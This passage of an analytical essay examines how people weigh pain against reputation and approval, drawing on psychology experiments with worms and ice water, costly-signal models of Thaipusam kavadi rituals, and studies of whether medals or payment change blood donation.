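Both groups rated the worms about equally disgusting, roughly 5.5 on a seven-point scale. This slightly supports independence, since a serious threat to their reputation did not make the worms seem less revolting.

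High scorers were also more worried about their reputation (4.65 out of 7, compared with 2.33), and among them, those who chose the worms were more worried than those who didn't. According to Vonasch and colleagues, worry accounts for about 72 per cent of the score's effect on choices. But the students answered the questions about their choice after making it, so those who had just had worms crawling over their hand may have remembered being more worried than they were, because that would justify their choice.

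### A hand in ice water

In a follow-up, Vonasch and colleagues gave 88 students the same test and the same threat, but replaced the worms with a tank of water just above freezing, which they described as a "pain machine". About 27 of the 43 high scorers (62.8 per cent) chose the tank to escape the threat, compared with 4 of the 45 low scorers (8.9 per cent).

The instructions were to keep the hand in until the pain became unbearable, so the students decided how much to endure. Someone who cared only about the e-mail could have declared the pain unbearable after five seconds. On average, the students lasted 64 seconds and rated the pain 5.37 out of 7.

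The simple sum does not easily explain those 64 seconds. Once a student has escaped the e-mail, each further second adds only pain, so the student should pull out almost at once. Perhaps they felt bound by the instructions, or didn't want the research assistant to think them feeble or dishonest. If so, their reputation with the assistant also affected what they did, and the experiment did not measure that effect separately.

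### The value of the threat

Under the logistic choice rule, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing the worms equal β × D, where D is the harm from the e-mail minus the unpleasantness of the worms. The worms are the same for both groups, so subtracting one group's log-odds from the other's cancels out the worms' unpleasantness and leaves the effect of the score.

| | Worms | Ice water |
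|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the ordeal, high score | −0.83 | 0.52 |
| Log-odds of the ordeal, low score | −3.20 | −2.33 |
| Difference | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.8 to 3.9 | 1.7 to 4.0 |

A high score multiplied the odds of choosing the worms by nearly 11, so the threat offset about 2.4 units of aversion to them. If the low score was no threat at all, the full aversion was 3.2 units, and the e-mail would have to be about a third worse before half of the high scorers chose the worms.

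The interval is wide mainly because only two low scorers touched the worms. If one had, the difference would be 3.1, and if four had, it would be 1.6. Both said that even their low score threatened their reputation, so the low group is not a neutral baseline. For most of the group, the score was, if anything, mildly good news, and on average they rather wanted to share it (5.55 out of 7). So 2.37 measures the difference between a very bad report and a slightly flattering one.

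The two experiments allow a modest test of the simple sum. Both used the same e-mail, so if the simple sum is right and the students chose equally consistently, the threat should carry the same weight whether they avoid it by enduring worms or ice. The two estimates differ by 0.5, well within the margin of error. But with so few students, the experiments would probably have missed a difference even if the threat had weighed 50% more in one than in the other.

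Each extra point of worry among the students added 0.89 to the log-odds of choosing the worms but only 0.33 to those of choosing the ice. If reputation had a constant weight, the two effects should be similar. The difference could easily be noise, or it could mean that a seven-point scale is a poor measure of how much a good name is worth.

The difference between men and women better fits a simple weighing of the ordeal against reputation, in which people facing the same threat should refuse more often if they find the ordeal worse. Among the high scorers, about 8 of 14 men touched the worms but only 6 of 32 women, although the women were just as worried about their reputation. The women dreaded the worms more, and in the ice-water experiment, men and women chose the ordeal equally often. The sample of men is small, but the difference is a reminder that 2.37 is an average over people with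 very different aversions to worms.

### Disbelief, guilt and numbness

Many students doubted that anyone would send the e-mail or that it would hurt them if sent. Of the high scorers who let the researchers share their score, 56 per cent did not agree that they had worried about their reputation, and 22 per cent thought that sharing scientific results was important enough to outweigh looking racist. Vonasch and colleagues conclude that the experiment underestimates how many people would touch worms to protect their names, and they are probably right about the doubters. The three students who left matter less, since the share willing to touch the worms is 29 per cent if they are counted as refusing and 35 per cent if they are counted as willing.

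Guilt could also push the figures up. A student who has just learned that they are "extremely racist" may feel guilty and think they deserve a minute in ice water. High scorers had received worse news about themselves than low scorers, as well as a worse threat. Vonasch and colleagues say that they largely held the implications for self-image constant, but this is true only of the two options each student chose between, neither of which changes the student's score. In the ice-water experiment, worry about reputation explained only part of the effect, which leaves some room for guilt. A third group could help test for guilt if its students received a score of 97 and no e-mail, and were invited to try the ice water anyway.

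The threat may also change the pain itself. *Effects of rejection intensity and rejection sensitivity on social approach behavior* cites evidence that people who expect to lose some of their friends become more sensitive to pain, while people who expect to lose all of them become more tolerant. *Pain of Threatened Self* also reports conflicting results: social threat increased sensitivity in some studies, but exclusion raised tolerance in experiments by DeWall and Baumeister. If a score of 97 numbed the students, the ice hurt them less than it hurt the low scorers, and some of the 2.85 is due to numbness rather than concern for a good name. Those who took the ice rated it about equally painful in both groups, but only four of them had low scores.

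The worm experiment also tests disgust rather than pain, so only the ice-water experiment directly tests pain against reputation. No direct replication of either experiment seems to exist, which is a serious gap for a finding that rests on 185 students at one university.

### Losing approval and gaining it

The students were trying to avoid disapproval, but the woman on the jetty wants her friends to cheer, so she may trade pain for approval at quite a different rate.

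People usually mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining it, and the same may be true of approval. Vonasch and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people are more eager to avoid and punish partners with bad reputations than to seek out partners with good ones. If so, falling below ordinary decency harms a person more than rising equally far above it helps.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to jump into cold water. The cold counts for −6, a rise in her friends' opinion of her counts for 4, and an equal fall counts for −8. She won't jump if her friends will cheer when she does and think no less of her when she doesn't. She will jump if they have dared her and will call her a coward for refusing. An analyst who used the dare to estimate how much pain she would accept for approval would expect her to accept twice as much for the cheer as she really would.

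The simple sum could still hold despite this asymmetry, because standing, like money, could have diminishing returns. Fixed size fails only if the value of a given standing depends on where the person started, and there is some laboratory evidence that it does. People who care about others' opinions seem to lie more to avoid slipping in a public ranking than to climb it, and the amount of lying drops abruptly between a small loss and a small gain. A smoothly curved value for standing would not produce that drop.

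A small change to the Florida experiments could test this for pain. Students could share a low racism score without enduring any pain, so the experiments didn't show how much they would have endured to share it. An experimenter could e-mail out a flattering score only if the student put a hand in the ice, then compare how many students did so with how many did so to suppress a damning score. For a fair comparison, the two e-mails would have to change readers' opinions by the same amount, which the experimenter could check by asking some readers.

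### What a good name is for

Vonasch and colleagues think people protect their reputations so that others will cooperate with them, since a person others think immoral may lose jobs, friends and housing. In Scientific American's *How Much Sacrifice Is Your Reputation Worth?*, Vonasch says that reputation helps you "gain access to all of the things you want in society". On this view, a student who chooses the ice accepts a minute of discomfort to protect benefits that last for years.

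The researchers also surveyed people about much larger sacrifices. Of 111 Americans recruited online, 40 per cent said they would rather spend a year in jail and come out with a clean name than stay free and have their community label them a criminal forever. In a sample of 162 students, 70 per cent said they would rather lose their dominant hand than have a swastika tattooed on their face and never be able to explain it. These choices were hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by making them. The researchers asked about several jail terms and several limbs but published results for only one of each. The full results could have shown how much jail time people would accept for a clean name.

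Someone who doesn't value approval for itself might still choose a year in jail over a bad name, to protect their earnings. Vonasch and colleagues cite evidence that a criminal conviction is associated with a 10 to 30 per cent fall in annual earnings. Over a forty-year career, even a 10 per cent fall adds up to four years' pay, while a year in jail costs about one year's pay. Jail has many harms besides lost pay, which may be why most people refused it.

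The researchers also used the World Values Survey, in which more than 150,000 people in 100 countries rated how well various descriptions fitted them. The description about behaving properly and avoiding "anything people would say is wrong" averaged 4.44 out of 6, behind living in secure surroundings (4.60) but well ahead of being rich (3.14). This is weak evidence about trade-offs, because nobody had to give up security or money for a better reputation. A person could also rate the description highly because they care about behaving properly, whatever people say.

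An experimenter could test whether people also value approval for itself by sending the e-mail to a university on another continent, whose students the participant will never meet. If reputation is only a means, hardly anyone should put a hand in ice water to stop the e-mail. The experimenter could also compare two embarrassing reports that lower readers' opinions equally, one that a student cheats their friends and one that the student sings horribly. Unlike bad singing, cheating drives away partners, so on the cooperation view people should suffer more to hide the cheating.

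Vonasch and colleagues do not clearly separate a person's own reasons for protecting a reputation from evolutionary ones. If human ancestors who guarded their names received more help and left more children, their descendants may hate disapproval without thinking about the benefits of avoiding it. Cooperation would then explain why the drive exists, but approval would still be a primary reward. An inherited drive would also better explain why some people in the surveys preferred immediate death to a bad name after death.

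### Pain in front of an audience

Experiments with an audience come closer than the threatening e-mail to showing what people will do to gain approval, rather than just to keep it, because someone who endures pain in front of a friend may hope to impress them.

In an experiment from Edwards's doctoral thesis, *Social contextual influences on the experience of pain in men and women* (2018), 48 people put a hand in water at about 1°C twice, once with a silent observer sitting opposite and once without. The observer was a friend they had brought for half of them and a stranger for the other half. They kept the hand in for 43.5 seconds on average with the observer and 36.9 without, and they took about four seconds longer to say that the water hurt when the observer was there.

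People in the friend group lasted much longer than people in the stranger group, at 51 seconds against 29, but wanting a friend's good opinion may not explain the gap. The men in the friend group lasted 68 seconds even when the friend was out of the room, against 32 for the men in the stranger group. The observer's presence added about 11 seconds for the men with friends and 3 for the men with strangers, and Edwards found no significant difference between the effects of a friend's and a stranger's presence. With only 12 men in each group, the friend group may just have had tougher men in it. The experiment also had a two-minute limit, so a man who reached it without his friend couldn't last any longer with his friend watching. The experimenter was there throughout, so even the people without an observer had someone watching them.

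Edwards, Eccleston and Keogh (2017) report this experiment and two others, totalling 144 pairs, in *Observer influences on pain*. An observer raised pain tolerance overall, and male friends had the largest effect on men. According to the commentary *Psychosocial factors and their influence on the experience of pain*, the team attributes this to men acting stoically to look good to their peers. The commentary adds that traits such as expecting the worst from pain may have contributed. Such traits can't easily explain why the same person lasts longer with an observer than without one, but they could explain differences between groups.

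An audience could raise tolerance in two ways. The hope of approval could add to the value of staying in the water, as in the simple sum, or company could make the water hurt less, which would violate independence. In Edwards's experiment, people rated the pain higher with an observer (61.7 out of 100) than without one (56.7). This favours the simple sum because it suggests that they stayed in until the pain was worse. It isn't conclusive, since people who want to look brave have a reason to stay in for a long time and then report severe pain.

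Shocks avoid part of this problem because the experimenter fixes their strength and people can't prolong them. *The Social Modulation of Pain*, a systematic review, describes two experiments in which Kleck and colleagues gave men shocks with and without an observer. With an observer, the men showed less discomfort and reported less pain. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that is much harder to fake than a calm expression, was also lower. In the experiment with an observer behind a one-way window, the effects on expression and sweating grew with the strength of the shock. If an observer reduces strong pain more than weak pain, then pain and approval are not independent.

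Later results are mostly similar. In *Pain expectation and avoidance in the social context*, people with another participant in the room rated shocks as less painful and were slower to stop them. Older adults in *Experiencing Pain Alone and in the Presence of Others* found pain less unpleasant in front of a stranger than alone. But in *Smiling in Pain*, people's ratings of painful heat didn't depend on whether the experimenter could see them. That was the only difference between the conditions, and it may have been too small to matter.

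An audience can also be unpleasant. *Stress Strengthens Memory of First Impressions of Others' Positive Personality Traits* used a standard stress procedure in which volunteers hold a hand in ice water while an experimenter watches and a camera supposedly records their faces. The procedure relies on people's fear of being judged to add to the stress. The friends on the jetty might therefore make the jump harder as well as more rewarding, particularly if one of them is filming.

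## Painful religious vows and the respect they earn

In the Florida experiments, the worms and the ice had no connection with the e-mail. Offering to suppress it in return for an hour of filing would have protected the students' names just as well. But when a man walks in a religious procession with a skewer through his cheeks, onlookers approve of him partly for bearing the pain. He would probably earn less approval without the skewer, and if so, the independence assumption fails.

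The best-studied example is the kavadi ritual of Thaipusam, a festival that Tamil Hindus hold in January or February for the god Murugan. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues, 2025) describes the ritual as practised there. Devotees spend ten days fasting, praying and decorating their kavadis, portable altars that often weigh more than 50 kg. They then carry the altars in a procession that lasts for hours, or pull them along with hooks through their skin. Some men wear a single piercing, while others cover almost their whole body in hooks, spikes and rods. Women usually do something milder, such as carrying a pot of milk on their head, sometimes with pierced cheeks.

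Tamils don't have to take part every year. Many do only when they have made a vow to Murugan, for instance to ask for a cure or thank him for solving a problem.

### The costly-signal model

Suppose villagers want to know which of their neighbours are committed to the community, because committed people repay loans and turn up to help. Asking doesn't work, since everyone will claim to be committed. A costly signal solves this problem. People believe it because the act would be too burdensome for someone who lacked the quality it shows.

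Say that a reputation for commitment is worth 6, and that a unit of pain costs a committed man 1 and an uncommitted man 2. If onlookers take everyone who completes an ordeal of x units to be committed, the totals are:

committed man: 6 − x

uncommitted man: 6 − 2x

An ordeal of between 3 and 6 units separates committed men from uncommitted ones, because the committed man gains from any ordeal of less than 6 units and the uncommitted man loses from any of more than 3. At 4 units, the committed man gains 2 and the uncommitted man would lose 2, so only committed men take part, and onlookers are right to believe that those who do are committed.

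A milder ordeal also attracts men who are not committed. Suppose the village has 100 committed men and 100 uncommitted men, and the ordeal involves 2 units of pain, which an uncommitted man will accept only for at least 4 units of approval. He would join if pierced men received 6. But as uncommitted men join, onlookers become less sure that a pierced man is committed, and they approve of him less. Approval stops falling at 4, when 50 uncommitted men have joined and two thirds of the pierced men are committed (2/3 × 6 = 4). With no pain, everyone takes part, onlookers learn nothing about who is committed, and each man receives 3.

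| Units of pain | Approval for taking part | Committed man's total | Uncommitted man's total | Committed man's total if approval were fixed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 (stays away) | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 (stays away) | −8 (stays away) | −1 |

The last column is the simple sum. If approval were fixed, a painless version of the ritual would always be best, and it would be hard to explain why anyone used a skewer. But if the pain is the signal, the painless version earns only half as much approval as the 4-unit version.

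The committed men would be better off if the ritual didn't exist. Each ends up with 2 after the 4-unit ordeal, whereas without the ritual onlookers couldn't tell who was committed and would give every man 3. But a committed man can't get the 3 by staying at home while the others take part, because onlookers would then think he was uncommitted. The ritual benefits the committed men only if they make up less than a third of the village, because without it onlookers would then give each man less than 2.

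### Cheaper pain or a larger reward

In the example, committed people mind pain less. This could be true if they grew up around the ritual and got used to it, but the model also works without this assumption. Suppose each unit of pain subtracts 2 from everyone's total, and a committed man also expects a benefit worth 4 from Murugan. At 4 units of pain, his total is 6 + 4 − 8 = 2, and the total for a man who expects nothing from Murugan is 6 − 8 = −2. These are the same totals as before, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by watching who takes part.

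Kundtová Klocová and colleagues favour the second version, and they tested both by asking people what they expected. Research assistants approached Tamils and Christians in public places in Mauritius, and 369 people completed the survey. Each person looked at a photograph and imagined doing what it showed. Roughly half saw a devotee with a kavadi or a pot, and the rest saw a hiker with a heavy backpack.

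About 77 per cent of Tamils thought the kavadi would hurt only a little or not at all, compared with 41 per cent of Christians. That fits the first version, but Tamils regard a show of pain as a sign of insincerity or unworthiness, so they have a reason to understate how much it hurts. About 76 per cent of Tamils expected to spend more than 4,000 rupees on the ritual, compared with 54 per cent of Christians. Tamils also expected larger benefits. When asked whether the ritual would help with money troubles, they most often answered "certainly".

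So the evidence modestly favours the explanation that devotees expect a larger reward over the explanation that pain bothers them less. The model is about people who are tempted to fake devotion, and few of the Christians are likely to have been tempted to fake devotion to Murugan. Comparing devout and lukewarm Tamils would test the model more directly, and Kundtová Klocová and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

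One result seems to count against any theory in which enduring pain brings benefits. When asked whether more intense participation would make the benefits more likely, respondents in both groups most often answered "not at all". The researchers suspect that the photographs already showed as much intensity as their mostly middle- and upper-class respondents thought proper. The model can also explain the answer if extra pain adds nothing once an ordeal is hard enough to keep the uncommitted away. A fifth unit of pain would then leave approval at 6. But this can't explain why some men go further and cover themselves in hooks, unless onlookers distinguish several degrees of commitment.

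### What the neighbours think

Eleanor Power, an anthropologist, spent 20 months in two villages in Tamil Nadu, South India, to find out whether onlookers think better of people who suffer. For *Discerning devotion* (2016), she recorded who went to temple or church, who walked on hot coals and who became possessed by a god. She also asked villagers which of their neighbours they saw as devout, generous, hardworking, physically strong, influential, of good character, knowledgeable about ritual or good at giving advice. Counting how often people named each neighbour gives a rough measure of reputation.

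People who put more into religious life had better reputations among their neighbours, both for devotion and for generosity and other qualities that benefit others. After the annual Hindu festival, a slightly larger share of villagers than before called those who had performed greater and more demanding acts strong and hardworking.

However, Power says that regular worship did slightly more for a person's standing than dramatic acts such as swinging from a crane on hooks (*Study*, 2016, a press release from the Santa Fe Institute, where she then worked). The two also seem to communicate different things. According to *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, Power found that regular worshippers were more likely to be named as generous and devout, while people who performed costly acts were more likely to be named as devout and as good advisers.

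This result counts against the idea that onlookers reward pain as such. It doesn't refute the broader prediction that a painless version of a ritual earns less approval, because regular worship isn't a painless version of fire-walking. Worship takes an hour or so each time, repeatedly for years, and a faker who didn't care about the goddess would have to keep it up despite being bored. Onlookers may reward any hardship that an uncommitted person wouldn't put up with, and tedium could earn their approval as well as pain does.

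A fairer test would hold the occasion constant and vary the pain. The village festival comes close, because people fulfil their vows there in several ways. Power (2018), in *Collective ritual and social support networks in rural South India*, mentions villagers who pierce their cheeks with a spear and others who pour milk over the image of the goddess. The slight rise after more demanding acts is therefore the most direct evidence that a painless vow earns less. It is rather weak evidence for the model, though, because the model also requires onlookers to infer commitment, and a person can display strength and hard work simply by getting through an ordeal such as carrying a flaming pot.

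The survey in Mauritius compared the kavadi with a hike that took similar effort but had no religious meaning. Both Tamils and Christians thought the ritual would make people trust them more than the hike would, so effort alone evidently doesn't earn much trust. But even the Tamils' most common answer was only that the kavadi was "a little bit likely" to make others trust them, so they judged the reward to be small.

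Two other findings suggest that the villagers Power studied were looking for information, as the model requires. In ProSocial World's *What Does the Onlooker See?* (2017), Power writes that they gave more credit to people who combined different kinds of religious act, and watched what young people did particularly closely. Villagers who use fire-walking to judge character should care most about it in people they don't yet know well, whereas a fire-walker's age shouldn't matter if they simply admire the act. If they are judging character, the same burn earns a man of 20 more approval than a man of 60, so an analyst can't work out the amount of approval from the amount of pain alone.

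### Giving after the ordeal

For the signal to be honest, people who undergo the ordeal must be more committed than those who don't. In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality*, Xygalatas, Mitkidis and colleagues (2013) measured how much men in Mauritius gave to the temple after attending a collective prayer with singing, performing the kavadi, or watching it. According to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, each man had ten 20-rupee coins and could donate any of them anonymously. The anonymity is useful because a man can't improve his reputation with a gift nobody can trace to him.

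Joseph Bulbulia, one of the researchers, says in *Pain makes people more charitable* (2013) that giving was almost twice as high after the painful ritual. PsyPost's *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity* reports that there were 86 men and that donations rose with pain even after the researchers controlled for age, religiosity and temple attendance.

This study supports the signalling account less than it seems to, though the account's supporters often cite it. The men who only watched also gave more than the men who had prayed. Bulbulia says that performing the kavadi did not predict how much a man gave, but the amount of pain he associated with it did. If the piercings distinguished committed men from uncommitted ones, the pierced men should have given more than the unpierced men beside them.

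A better reading may be that the ritual makes people generous for a while, whether they suffer or watch others suffer. Xygalatas told PsyPost that empathy probably plays an important role. Onlookers could still be right to expect generosity from a man who has just finished the procession, but his generosity would be an effect of the pain rather than a quality he already had, so it would be a poor guide to how he behaves months later. The researchers couldn't assign men to the kavadi at random, so a prior difference between the groups may also explain part of the result.

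### Who pays in piercings

*Social inequality and signaling in a costly ritual* (Xygalatas et al., 2021) is a field study of how a man's social status affects the way he takes part. According to a summary by LEVYNA, the Czech laboratory to which some of the team belong, low-status people's sacrifices were mostly physical, such as getting more piercings, while high-status people carried larger, more expensive kavadis.

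This is how a maximiser would behave if several kinds of sacrifice can show commitment. A rich man may earn in a day what a poor man takes a month to save, but a hook through the back hurts them both about equally. Each chooses the sacrifice that is smaller for him, so the rich man gives money and the poor man accepts the hook.

Differences in wealth also make the signal harder to interpret. A poor man with a hundred piercings may be no more committed than a rich man with one piercing and a magnificent altar. The poor man may just need more help, from his neighbours or from Murugan, and the rich man may be displaying his wealth. Maňo and Xygalatas say that young, low-status men use their bodies both to signal to others and to bargain with gods for their fortune.

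The two men also don't earn the same approval for the same pain. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues report that better-off Tamils often frown on very intense participation, so a twentieth piercing could raise a poorer man's standing and lower a richer man's. Xygalatas says in PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective* (2022) that women signal their devotion just as much as men but in other ways, such as showing signs of trance. If he is right, women can earn comparable approval with less pain because onlookers expect something different from them, but he says this still needs research.

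### Vows, elation and custom

Most devotees would give reasons other than their neighbours' approval. According to *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, a study of the kavadi, the benefits people most often mention are healing and better well-being for themselves and their families. The Tamils in the 2025 survey most often listed closeness to God and purification. A mother who has promised Murugan that she will pierce her cheek if her son recovers has a good reason to keep her promise even if nobody is watching.

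Belief in the vow competes with approval as a motive, but it also helps the ordeal work as a signal. In the second version of the model, belief is why the ordeal is worthwhile for the committed and not for others. *Faith in the Faithful* (Power, 2018) presents a related theory from the psychologist Joseph Henrich alongside the signalling account. Henrich argues that people learn whom to believe by watching for acts that would seem a sacrifice to anyone who didn't hold the beliefs. The mother's neighbours can therefore learn something about her from her cheek, even if she never thought about them.

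Approval alone may be too small to explain the pain. In the village Power studied for her 2018 paper, only 28 of the 248 Hindu adults in her survey had joined the procession of vow-takers at the previous festival. Staying away is so common that it can hardly mark a person as uncommitted. Suppose onlookers give 3 units of approval to someone who stays away in an ordinary year and 6 to someone who takes part. The ordeal then adds only 3 units, which doesn't outweigh 4 units of pain, even at the committed rate, so the rest of the reward would have to come from Murugan.

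People may also undergo these rituals because they feel wonderful afterwards. Power cites research in Spain and Mauritius which found that fire-walkers felt happier during and after the ritual. *The Fire-Walker's High* describes one of these settings, where people walk barefoot for hours on burning asphalt without food or water before they reach the coals, so they would probably feel better once it was over. PsyPost's *Extreme painful ritual appears to have a positive effect on psychophysiological well-being* (2019) describes a comparison of 19 men who underwent piercing with 20 men from the same community who didn't perform the ritual.

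A devotee who expects elation can count it as one more reward, but it is hard to separate from approval. The study of the kavadi's health effects reports that performers also get more support and recognition, and that they hang photographs of their piercings at home. Some of the elation may come from guests admiring the photographs. People also tend to make vows when things are going badly, and many would have felt better a few weeks later even without the piercing.

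Custom may also explain why some people take part. Some children carry a small kavadi or have a piercing from the age of seven or eight, and community leaders may have to lead the procession even if they don't want to. But custom doesn't easily explain why a man takes part this year and not last year, or why he chooses twenty piercings over one. In the survey, the people who thought Tamils took part to affirm their identity were mostly Christians.

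### Standing before the ritual

The most serious problem with the evidence on reputation is that a good reputation may be what enables people to walk on coals, rather than a result of doing so. *Building bigness* (2015), Power's doctoral thesis, says that villagers' social positions affect which religious acts they can undertake, and that these acts can bring gossip and censure. Having friends also makes a vow easier to carry out. In Mauritius, friends and relatives come to the house to build the kavadi, and the household gives a large dinner afterwards.

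In the talk *“Reputational Poverty Traps” & the reproduction of social inequality*, Power quotes a villager who worried about stumbling: "If I had fallen down, what would the world say of me?" Attempting the vow can gain or lose approval. Suppose that success adds 6, a fall subtracts 10, and the pain subtracts 4 either way. A committed person should then go ahead only if the chance of success is above 7/8, since 6 × 7/8 − 10 × 1/8 = 4. Someone whose neighbours will forgive a fall can accept a much higher risk of falling.

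Power, Marion Dumas and Jessie Barker built a model in which onlookers treat a person's prior standing as evidence of quality, and that standing also makes signalling less burdensome or more rewarding. In their simulations, signals were informative on average, but some prominent people of low quality kept a good name, and some obscure people of high quality could never earn one. For instance, in the worked example, if an uncommitted man's connections cut his burden from 2 to 1 per unit, he gains 2 from the 4-unit ordeal and passes for committed.

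The slight rise in reputation after the festival is harder to explain this way, because villagers' views of the same people changed. That explanation fits the link between ritual and practical help better. *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* reports that people who worship regularly and perform costlier public acts both give and receive more support, but well-supported people may find those acts easier to perform. In her 2018 paper, Power also found that two vow-takers were 1.3 times as likely to have a supportive tie as two people who had not taken part together, with a p-value of 0.07. The effect shrank when she allowed for each person's own religious acts. She takes this to mean that seeing others make the sacrifice may matter more than sharing the experience, but her data come from one point in time, so she can't tell whether the vows or the ties came first.

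A man who accepts the skewer to win approval may still be maximising reward. He can add the values of the pain and the approval, as the simple sum requires, as long as he works out the approval separately for each amount of pain and for a man of his age and standing. It is therefore a mistake to set the approval at +6 before knowing what he will do.

Offering him a numbing cream would help separate his motives. If he wants only approval, he should use the cream when nobody will find out, because he keeps the 6 and avoids most of the pain. He should refuse it if the procession can see him apply it. If he promised the pain to Murugan, he should refuse the cream in private too.

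## Blood donation, public praise and payment

Giving blood is a much milder ordeal than carrying a kavadi. It takes about twenty minutes, involves a needle and some discomfort, and often earns praise. Blood banks and governments sometimes add rewards such as medals, gift cards and days off work. Under the simple sum, a positive reward can only raise an option's total, so none of these should make anyone less willing to give.

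In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors might reduce the supply of blood. Economists call this effect crowding out, because the payment weakens another motive for doing the same thing.

### Medals in an Italian town

Public praise can increase blood donations. Lacetera and Macis (2010), in *Social image concerns and prosocial behavior*, studied all the blood donors in an Italian town where people receive medals for reaching set numbers of donations. Donors gave more often just before they qualified for a medal, but only if the local newspaper announced the award and they received it at a public ceremony.

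Donors learn from any medal, publicised or not, that they have reached a milestone, so the publicity probably explains the extra donations, unless the publicised medals also differed in some other relevant way. Lacetera and Macis (2008) found no drop in donations after people reached the quota, so the medals led to more donations overall and did not just bring forward later ones.

This is what the simple sum predicts. The needle hurts as much as ever, and the ceremony adds approval.

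### Fifty kronor

The effect of payment is more complicated. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, invited Swedish students who were not yet blood donors to take the health examination required of new donors, which includes a blood test. They randomly assigned the students to three rooms. They offered students nothing in the first room, 50 kronor (about $7) in the second, and a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity in the third.

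| Share agreeing to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 262 students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| 153 women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| 109 men | About a third | About a third | About a third |

Payment reduced women's willingness to give blood by almost half, and letting them give the money to charity instead fully reversed the drop. The students could see what their classmates decided, because those who declined left the room while the others stayed to fill in a form and then took a bus to the hospital.

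The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. Across all the students, the drop from 43 to 33 per cent was not statistically significant. Each room had only about 50 women, so the drop among women was about 11 people. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women. When they controlled for field of study, the effect of payment on women just missed the usual 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.062).

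They also measured willingness to take the examination, not willingness to give blood. This is a smaller problem, since 78 per cent of the people examined at those sessions, most of whom came from the experiment, gave blood within a year.

If the effect is real, the charity option is the most informative part of the experiment. Mellström and Johannesson think the option worked because it let students show that they weren't doing it for the money. Another theory is that payment weakens people's inner motivation to help. They argue that this theory predicts the same result with and without the charity option, because a student who took the 50 kronor could have given it to the same charity herself. Of the 26 women who agreed when offered the charity option, 20 gave the money away.

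A less interesting explanation is that the charity option reminded students of a cause they cared about. Few people who keep $7 would then look for a children's cancer charity to give it to, so the third room gave most students a chance to do an extra good deed. A simple sum of costs and benefits could then explain why the charity option increased willingness to give blood, but not why payment alone reduced it.

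### How payment can reduce approval

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2005), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain crowding out by the doubt that a reward creates about a person's motives. In a simplified form, their theory gives a donor this payoff:

payoff = care for the cause + payment − cost + weight on image × (what onlookers infer from giving − what they infer from refusing)

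In the last section's costly-signal model, pain makes an act more convincing by keeping uncommitted people away. Payment can make an act less convincing by attracting people who don't care about the cause.

Suppose a town has 90 people, 40 of whom care about patients. Onlookers give 6 units of approval to someone they know cares and none to someone they know doesn't. If they are unsure, they give 6 units multiplied by the probability that the person cares. Without payment, 30 of the caring people donate and the other 10 are too frightened of needles. Only caring people donate, so each donor gets 6 units. Of the 60 people who don't donate, one in six cares, so each gets 1 unit. Donating therefore brings 5 more units of approval than refusing.

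Suppose that for one of these donors, the pain counts for 4 after subtracting the satisfaction she gets from helping. Her total is −4 + 5 = +1, so she gives blood.

The blood bank now offers a payment worth 2. This attracts 30 people who don't care about patients or their own image, and who barely mind needles. Only half of those giving blood now care about patients, so giving earns 3 in approval. Among people who still refuse, a third care, so refusing earns 2. The difference, which is the approval she gains by giving, has fallen from 5 to 1. Her total is now −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, so she refuses, even though the bank changed nothing except the payment.

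| Offer | Payment she keeps | Extra approval | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| Payment of 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Payment of 2, passed on to charity | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| Payment of 4 | 4 | 1 | +1 |

The charity option restores her approval because a person who only wanted money would have kept it. A payment of 4 also gets her to donate again, as long as it doesn't attract so many new people that her approval falls further. So a small payment can be worse than none, while a large one works. Mellström and Johannesson cite a similar experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which people did worse on a test when paid a small fee per correct answer than when paid nothing, and larger fees appeared to improve their performance.

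The effect on the blood supply depends on how many of the 30 original donors are like her. If she is the only one, the town loses one donor and gains 30. If all 30 are like her, they all leave, and the blood bank pays for the same number of donations that it used to get for free. If they all left and the payment attracted only 25 new people, donations would fall from 30 to 25.

Payment and approval are therefore not independent in this model. The donor still adds her rewards, but a forecaster who measured her approval before the payment and added 2 would predict +3 and be wrong by 4.

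### Seeking praise too openly

In this model, onlookers approve less of a paid donor because they aren't sure why she gave. Hafenbrädl (2026) argues in *Social Rewards Protection Theory* that they may even think less of her than of someone who did nothing. He suggests that people reserve praise, trust and status for good deeds that involve a sacrifice, and treat anyone who claims these rewards without making one as a kind of cheat.

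In one of his experiments, about 800 Americans read about Andy, who volunteers only to impress a woman he wants to date. They rated his morality at 4.63 out of 9 when he volunteered at a homeless shelter and 5.33 when he volunteered at a coffee shop, even though the shelter work did more good. The gap disappeared when Andy told the woman his real reason at the start. His motive was just as selfish, but he was no longer claiming to deserve admiration.

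Another experiment paired eight good deeds, including giving blood, with different reasons. Participants thought worse of people who did a good deed to gain praise, liking, trust or status than of people who bought two novels or went for a hike. They judged people less harshly if they wanted to feel good or to think well of themselves. Hafenbrädl combined the results for all eight deeds, so the effect might be smaller for blood donation, where donors visibly put up with a needle. He varied motives rather than pain, so the experiments also don't show how much approval a donor would lose if the needle didn't hurt.

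This makes the Italian medals slightly puzzling. The town still applauds a donor who hurries to the clinic just before qualifying for a medal, even though she looks a lot like someone who gives for praise. One likely reason is that the audience at the ceremony learns how many times she has given blood but not that she sped up near the end. Earning a medal for many donations also means enduring many needles, so onlookers can hardly accuse her of winning praise for little pain.

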